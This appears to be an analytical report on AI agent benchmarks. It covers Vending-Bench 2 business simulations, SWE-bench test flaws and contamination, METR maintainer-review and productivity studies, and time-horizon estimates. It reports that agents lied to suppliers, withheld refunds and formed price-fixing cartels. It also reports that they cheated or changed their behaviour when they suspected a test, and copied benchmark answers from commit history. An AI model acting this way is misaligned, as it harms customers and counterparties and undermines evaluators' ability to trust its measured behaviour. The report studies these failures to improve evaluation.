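| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Opus 5 made more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone and less when they competed. The order of Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 also reversed, but that may be due to chance, since they finished the Arena within $200 of each other after only four games. Arena balances can't be compared across rounds either, so Opus 5.5's $8,094 doesn't show that it did better than Opus 5, which finished with $7,000 against different rivals.

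Press reports sometimes confuse the two tests. TechRepublic describes the $11,182 as the result of "competitive vending machine operation", although Opus 5 earned it with no competitors. A reader of that article would conclude that the most ruthless agent had won, but it came second in the Arena.

### Balances and conduct in 2026

Running its business alone, Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, Futurism reported. According to Claude World, it falsely told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut. Its review of the year listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

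Opus 4.7 raised the single-player average to $10,937 while still inventing quotes from other suppliers. It received hundreds of refund requests and paid none of them. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and cited only real prices. It averaged $7,524 playing alone, well below Opus 4.7, but made more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson called GPT-5.5 "basically clean" and said it won by offering lower prices. It joined some price cartels, though in a later round it turned down every invitation.

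Andon Labs published *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* in May 2026, with the subtitle "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". The company found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than before, and told none of the lies that earlier models had told. It earned much less than its predecessors when running a business alone, and lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that lying had returned, but without the earlier profits. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. It earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran a business alone, and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. It was the only agent to start a cartel in the five Arena runs. In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs,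 compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Opus 5 set a single-player record in July. It broke 11 truces across six Arena runs, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

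The table shows each model's average single-player balance and the conduct that Andon Labs found in either version of the test. "Below $7,343" means the model was outside the top ten in September.

| Model | Balance alone | Claims to suppliers | Refunds | Price-fixing in Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Some false | Avoided | Organised a cartel |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Some false | Paid none | Took part |
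| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | True | Paid all | Took part, later refused |
| Opus 4.8 | Below $7,343 | No lies found | No false promises found | Took part |
| Fable 5 | Below $7,343 | Some false | Not reported | Started cartels |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No lies found | Paid $655 over six Arena runs | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Some false | Paid $8.54 over six Arena runs | Took part in all six games |
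| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies found | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Some false | Not reported | None found |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Some false | Refused most | None found |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Some false | Refused | Rejected it about 30 times |

These models would be hard to rank by their conduct. Opus 5.5 refused to collude but lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol didn't collude either, but it lied, kept goods a supplier had forgotten to charge for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. A single honesty score would require weighting these different wrongs.

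In November, Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model remembered the benchmark's research paper and kept suspecting traps. It thought a supplier's closure was a set-up and a customer's complaint was a test question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

### Whether honesty costs money

Refunds are the simplest case, because every dollar paid to a customer leaves the account. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. But Andon Labs put the gain from refusing refunds at about $424 a run at most, which is under 4% of Opus 5's single-player balance and far smaller than the usual variation between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 in refunds per Arena run and still finished ahead of Opus 5.

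False quotes may be worth more. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price, which cut the cost of each can by 26%. In another run, it lowered the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented them as its previous distributor's prices. An agent that buys thousands of cans over a year could gain a lot from lies like these, and Andon Labs' $424 figure doesn't include them.

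Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but it lost much of its money through poor judgement rather than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". That mistake cost over twenty times the most it could have saved by refusing refunds. It also left its machine mostly empty, overpriced its drinks and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Petersson pointed out, in a post collected by Backlist, that Anthropic had reported in its system card that Opus 4.8 was weak against adversarial agents.

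Earnings also depended heavily on a setting unrelated to honesty, which controls how much the model reasons. Opus 4.8 earned more at the "High" setting than at "Max". Andon Labs suspects that the longer reasoning filled the model's working memory sooner, so it had to summarise its history more than twice as often and lost details.

Opus 4.7 negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted, but it also invented competing quotes. Some of its advantage may have come from lying and some from bargaining harder, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two.

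GPT-6 Astra earned the highest balance on Vending-Bench 2, and Andon Labs says it never lied, so an agent can do well on the benchmark without lying. Astra might still have earned more if it had lied. To measure how honesty affects earnings, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without a rule against false statements and compare the balances, because differences between models mostly reflect how good they are at business.

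### When optimising an incomplete measure does harm

Theory gives a reason to expect trouble from a score based on money alone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies an agent whose measure omits some of the things its owner cares about. The paper describes the world by L attributes, such as profit, truthfulness to suppliers and fair treatment of customers. The owner's utility U increases with every attribute, but the agent's measure depends on only J of them (J < L) and increases with each of those. Every attribute has a lowest possible value.

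Resources are also limited. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s of the world are possible, and C increases as any attribute increases. Once the agent reaches the limit, it can get more of one attribute only by accepting less of another.

The first theorem shows that if the agent keeps improving its score on the measure until it settles in some state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent would not have settled, because it could still improve its score by reducing that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the measure includes.

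This result alone doesn't show that the owner ends up badly off. Suppose profit p and customer welfare w can add up to at most 10, and the owner's utility is p + w. An agent that raises profit to 1,010 by pushing customer welfare down to −1,000 leaves the owner's utility at 10, the same as if p and w were both 5. The owner is indifferent between the two outcomes because a unit of profit always makes up for a unit of harm to customers.

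The second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition under which optimising any measure of this incomplete kind can push the owner's utility below any chosen level, provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, the owner can't keep utility above a given level while one attribute gets worse without limit, whatever happens to the others. The example above fails this condition, but would meet it if each further unit of profit mattered less to the owner and each further unit of harm mattered more.

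Vending-Bench 2 meets these assumptions only in part. An agent does save money by refusing a refund at the customer's expense, but the harm is limited because it can't refuse more refunds than customers request. The theorem also applies to an agent that has reached the limit of what is possible, whereas today's agents earn about a quarter or less of what a strong human strategy is estimated to earn. Opus 4.8 could have made thousands more by avoiding scams and filling its machine, without being any less honest. The conflict should become sharper as agents run out of such improvements and dishonesty becomes one of the few ways left to earn more.

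Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies in which the owner keeps updating the measure as the attributes it omits start to get worse, or the agent leaves those attributes unchanged. Both are easier in a supervised business than in Vending-Bench 2, where the instruction stays the same all year and management never acts.

### Misconduct in a simulation

One objection is that the agents were playing a game. Andon Labs told them to do whatever it takes to make money, no real supplier lost any, and people who would never cheat in business still bluff at poker. The agents' reasoning partly supports this objection. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 also often recognised the simulation, and sometimes declined to collude in case the simulation was programmed to punish it. Its better conduct might therefore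 not carry over to a business where it expected no punishment.

However, the instruction didn't force any agent to lie. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were given the same task and didn't lie to suppliers. The sentence about the bank balance also doesn't make lying part of the game, whereas poker players have agreed that everyone may bluff. Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before pursuing it later in the same run. Its excuse fails by the standard of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models, which calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema, 2026).

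An agent's beliefs about the test could bias the results in either direction, so they may not predict how it would behave in a real business. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

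If the same holds for Vending-Bench 2, an agent that thinks Andon Labs is testing its business skill may lie more than it would in a real shop, and one that thinks the test is about ethics may lie less. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found such an effect on a different task. Fable 5.2 normally cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when it was told in the prompt that the benchmark measured agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. An agent that mistakes ordinary business problems for traps may also trade too cautiously, as Fable 5.2 seems to have done, and this can distort its balance.

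A more controlled test can at least distinguish an agent following orders from one choosing its own means. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) has 40 scenarios in which an agent carries out a multi-step task and has to meet a performance target. Each scenario has one version in which the instructions command the agent to achieve the result, and another in which the target creates pressure but nobody orders the agent to break a rule.

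Violation rates for the 12 models tested ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable, had the highest rate. Models often recognised their own actions as unethical when asked to judge them separately, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the violations. The models date from 2025, so their rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in late 2026, and the scenarios were artificial. But the benchmark scores violations directly, so an agent can't make up for breaking a rule by exceeding its target.

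### The real shop

Vending-Bench has a counterpart with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. They told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to make profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, its tools included notes, web search, control of prices and a way to talk to customers on the office's messaging system.

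The agent's mistakes mostly hurt its own profits. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold some goods for less than it had paid. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it also promised refunds it never processed and told customers it would meet them in person. When a promised refund never arrives, the customer's loss and the agent's balance are the same whether the agent is confused or has decided to keep the money, so an owner would have to read the trajectory to find out which problem needs fixing.

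For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools, including a system for tracking customers and orders, and added another agent as its chief executive. Anthropic thought the first version had probably struggled because it lacked such support. Vending-Bench 2 based its dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands on experience with real vending machines like those Claudius ran.

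By August 2025, Andon Labs was operating seven real machines, which had made more than $14,000 in sales. That figure isn't comparable with a Vending-Bench balance, because it doesn't subtract the cost of the stock. The company's staff could check almost every customer interaction by hand, while other AI agents searched the much larger record of reasoning and tool use for misbehaviour (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project then grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

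Claudius was too generous, whereas many of the simulated agents of 2026 were too ruthless. We can't attribute the difference to Claudius having real customers, because it also ran on Sonnet 3.7, a much older and weaker model. A fair comparison would give the same model the same instruction in both settings. The real shop would also need to run long enough for cheated customers to stop buying and for suppliers to share what the agent had told them, since these are the consequences of dishonesty that a simulation can most easily leave out.

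## Repairing software: passing tests and being accepted by maintainers

Programmers write tests, small programs that run software and check what it does. A benchmark for software repair can therefore grade the fix for a bug with tests from the project the bug came from. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, does this. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. A company that pays for an agent cares mostly about how much of its programmers' time the agent saves. An agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

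### From bug report to score

Each SWE-bench task is based on a resolved issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, meaning a change to the code. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

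The tests come from the pull request, the set of changes that a human programmer originally made to fix the bug. The programmer wrote the tests to check that fix, so they can give the wrong result when used to grade a different fix.

Suppose a function turns a name into initials, and someone reports that it crashes when a name has two spaces in a row. The hidden test runs it on "Ada Lovelace" with two spaces and checks that the answer is "AL". An agent that replaces each double space with a single one passes, although three spaces in a row still crash the function. Suppose also that the human programmer wrote a helper function called clean_name, and the test calls it directly. An agent that fixes the bug completely but gives its helper another name will fail.

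A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is very close to the second case. The issue is a request for diagrams that show the type hints in a program. The human fix added a function called get_annotation, which is not mentioned in the issue, and the hidden tests import it by name. Many valid fixes therefore fail at the import, before the tests check their behavior.

OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. It released them that August as a more reliable subset in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), and AI companies soon made scores on this subset a standard part of their model launches.

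Even imperfect tests measure an agent's success much better than a count of the patches it submits. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but only 44% of its runs passed the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a patch on 70% of runs and passed on 50%. A company that monitored only whether its agent had returned a patch would prefer GPT-5. Companies often have little else to monitor, because a new bug rarely comes with a trustworthy test.

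Mehta also gave the agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model edited the correct code in 60–90% of these runs. SWE-bench doesn't penalise this error, because all its tasks require a change. The airline tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing have the opposite flaw.

### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, published a study that compared the tests with the judgement of project maintainers. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Together they reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The models were Claude Sonnet (versions 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5), Claude 4 Opus and GPT-5.

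The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from an AI. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason. Unlike in a normal review, they couldn't run the project's automatic checks on old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents, since maintainers often ask for them.

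Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, which METR defines as the length of task that a model completes half the time, dropped from about 50 minutes to about 8.

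The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one in ten bad patches, a merge rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The adjustment may also err in the other direction. The human patches were already part of the projects, so the maintainers may have recognised some of them and accepted them more readily. The true baseline would then be below 68%, and METR's adjusted figure for the agents would be too low.

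The gap remains under a more lenient standard, so fussiness about details doesn't explain it. METR also asked how close each patch was to something the maintainer would merge, and counted any patch that was at least 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, so the variation between projects could be due to differences between reviewers. METR also found that merge rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. It calls this weak evidence, and rightly, because the difference shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

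### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers could reject a patch because it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, because it broke other code, or because it didn't fix the bug. A badly written patch that works does meet the standard SWE-bench was designed to test, so the objection is that the benchmark tests too little. A patch that passes without fixing the bug shows that the tests were wrong, as with the initials function that still crashes on three spaces. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that such functional failures made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

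The mix of reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed them without working. Claude 4 Opus had a merge rate only slightly higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, where the earlier model's had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the best Claude models, but its code quality was clearly weaker than that of the Claude models, which pass rates alone would not show.

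METR's most important caveat is that the agents got only one try. A human contributor whose patch is rejected can read the comments and send a better version, and METR thinks better instructions or a round of feedback could solve many of the quality problems. The study therefore measures how often a patch is usable without revision and doesn't establish a limit on what the agents can do. The newest model it tested also dates from September 2025, so maintainers may no longer reject half of the patches that pass the tests when the agents are those available at the end of 2026. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, similarly said that even a large gap can close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

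### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. In February 2026 it reported that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws.

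In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify, as with get_annotation. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the issue didn't mention. One of these tasks involves nthroot_mod, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, where both remainders are 0. An agent can add this case correctly and still fail, because the human programmer fixed two other issues in the same pull request and the tests cover all three.

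The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI estimated earlier. The other 362 tasks may also have faults, but probably of another kind. Tests that o3 regularly passed can't be impossible to satisfy, but they may be too easy.

An agent that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%. The best models scored close to that, so there was little room left for legitimate progress. Some of the progress also seemed to come from models having learned the answers beforehand. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, that is about six percentage points, as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months.

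One of the 31 came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests required a parameter called edit_only that the issue didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, and companies train models on public code, so the fixes and even the release notes may be in the training data. This is called contamination, and it makes the effect of flawed tests worse. When a test requires a name that nobody could work out from the issue, a model that has memorized the human fix will pass it, even if a better programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail.

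To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the human fix, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one task from its ID number alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much this raised each model's score, and a model that can recall a fix under repeated questioning may not use it in an ordinary attempt. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

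The audit also affects how to read the two studies of the same benchmark. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. It had checked patches for 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected valid work, but the sample wasn't random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. If the tests wrongly rejected more patches than METR assumed, the agents' merge rates were higher than it reported, and the gap between test scores and merge rates was smaller. The finding that about half the passing patches were unacceptable would still hold, since it concerns only patches that passed.

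Tests that reject correct fixes could distort Mehta's results more. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and none passed. The five patches for a task were usually similar, and Mehta concludes that the model kept misreading the issue in the same way. But the results would look the same if the model kept writing the same correct fix and the test kept rejecting it. Someone would have to read the patches to tell which had happened.

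### What happened to the successor

OpenAI recommended that developers move from SWE-bench Verified to Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, and the Center for AI Safety made the same switch. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has 500, all in Python. Other parts of SWE-bench Pro use private code that models are less likely to have seen. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

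The recommendation lasted only a few months. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied the answer from the project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that under the replacement benchmark, the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

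An evaluator can prevent this kind of copying. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the project's history after the date of the issue when it runs the benchmark. However, an evaluator cannot remove a fix that the model has already learned.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's next audit, of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken, 34.1% of the set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

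Most of the faults were familiar. Some tests were too strict, and some prompts left out requirements or pointed the agent in the wrong direction. In a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. The engineers also found that in 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault was weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The AI-assisted review put this figure at 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

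The top score of 80.3% looks oddly high given these figures. Leaving aside the tasks with weak tests, the engineers thought about 25% of the benchmark was broken in ways that should make good work fail, so an honest agent should have scored no more than around 75%. The engineers may have been too strict, or the model may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, or remembered or copied some of the answers, but the score alone doesn't show which.

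By October 2026, AI companies had mostly stopped reporting SWE-bench scores when they launched new models. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, collected nine coding benchmarks from the launch reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. SWE-bench Verified was not among them, and only the Opus report still included SWE-bench Pro.

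Only two of the eight benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues could analyse in detail come with an explicit statement of what ability they measure, a problem that better tests wouldn't solve. For SWE-bench Pro, they had to infer "software development capability" from its description of the tasks. Writing a patch to match a description is one part of software development, so a pass rate is little evidence of whether an agent can work out what users need, design a system, review someone else's code or keep a project in order for years. Berndt and colleagues conclude that anyone who reads a pass rate as a measure of general ability needs evidence that the tasks and the grading cover that ability, but they don't conclude that the benchmarks are invalid.

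Some newer benchmarks are designed to grade what maintainers care about. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses criteria written by the maintainers of open-source projects. A patch that fails a blocking criterion gets zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for factors such as test quality and whether it sticks to the task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. The gap between the best and worst of six listed models grew from 8 points to 22, so the harder version separates them better.

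FrontierCode also has weaknesses. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the results. A language model applies some of the criteria, and its ratings need to be checked against the judgments of real maintainers. The tasks are private, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers but also prevents outsiders from examining the tasks, as OpenAI did with the two SWE-bench sets.

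In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. Princeton now reports such a second score for the airline tasks. A private benchmark could also provide most of this information if its owner let an independent auditor see the tasks.

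### Measuring the time saved

A maintainer may reject a patch that still saves a programmer hours of work, or accept one that took longer to get from the agent than it would have taken to write by hand. In 2025, METR directly measured how AI affects the time developers spend on tasks. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

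In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. The result surprised many people, including METR, because the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR's later study of maintainers makes the result somewhat less surprising, because many of those successes would have needed more work before maintainers accepted them. The trial tested tools from early 2025 on developers who knew their own code extremely well, so a company can learn very little from it about what an agent would do for the company today.

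METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning not to rely on them.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
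| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so by themselves they don't show that AI saved any time. METR still thinks it probably did, and that the trial underestimated how much. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

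Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts the time to one hour on five of them but makes no difference on the other five. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 55. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will find no saving.

The developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. Some did better work or chose different tasks when they could use AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. All these problems grow as AI tools become more useful, which makes the measure less reliable.

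METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The participants couldn't pick a task that suited the AI, so the comparison is much cleaner. But the pilot covers only one task, with an obvious numerical target, and because it compares two models with each other, it doesn't measure how much time either saves compared with using no AI.

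Time saved can also differ from value gained. Suppose AI lets a programmer build a chart in one hour instead of ten, making her ten times as fast on that task. If the chart was worth only two hours of her time, she would not have built it without AI, and her hour has produced only two hours' worth of value. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately, defining value by what workers, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. The median answers implied that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain is so large, and its first trial had already shown that developers can badly misjudge their own speed.

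### Which measure to use

Suppose an agent writes a patch that passes every test, but the maintainer rejects it because it duplicates a function the project already has. A programmer then removes the duplicate in ten minutes, so the job takes one hour instead of four. The patch passed the tests and saved three hours, but it failed by the maintainer's standard.

Tests are the right choice for making many quick, repeatable comparisons, such as checking whether a change to an agent made it worse. They can also stop a broken patch before a person spends time on it. Test scores are poor evidence of how good a model is once the answers are public, and a difference of a few points means little when a fifth or more of the tasks may be faulty.

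Maintainer review is a better guide than passing tests to how much an agent can do unsupervised. A company that wants to merge patches without reworking them needs to know what share its own reviewers would accept, and it would learn more about this from a sample of a hundred recent patches than from any public score. The sample should include some human-written patches, as METR's did, because a 50% merge rate is much closer to human performance when colleagues get 68% than when they get 95%.

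We can't decide whether an agent is worth its price without measuring time or value, though these are the hardest things to measure well. The measurement has to include everyone's time. If an agent saves a programmer three hours but adds four hours of review for the maintainer, it has slowed the project down, even though it would look like a success in a trial that timed only the programmer.

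## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish: three scores from the same runs

METR measures how hard a task is for an agent by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. The estimate depends on which runs count as successes. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs: about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

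### From human time to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

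p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and b that best match the agent's successes and failures.

Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The agent has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

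Real agents show a similar drop. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) quotes both figures. A company that needs 80% success should therefore expect less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives about half a minute, but that estimate is unreliable.

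A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The person in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project, so an experienced employee might need much less than two hours for the same job. The agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

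### How loose the estimates are

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released that January, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The change raised the 50% horizon of the same GPT-5 model from 138 minutes to 214.

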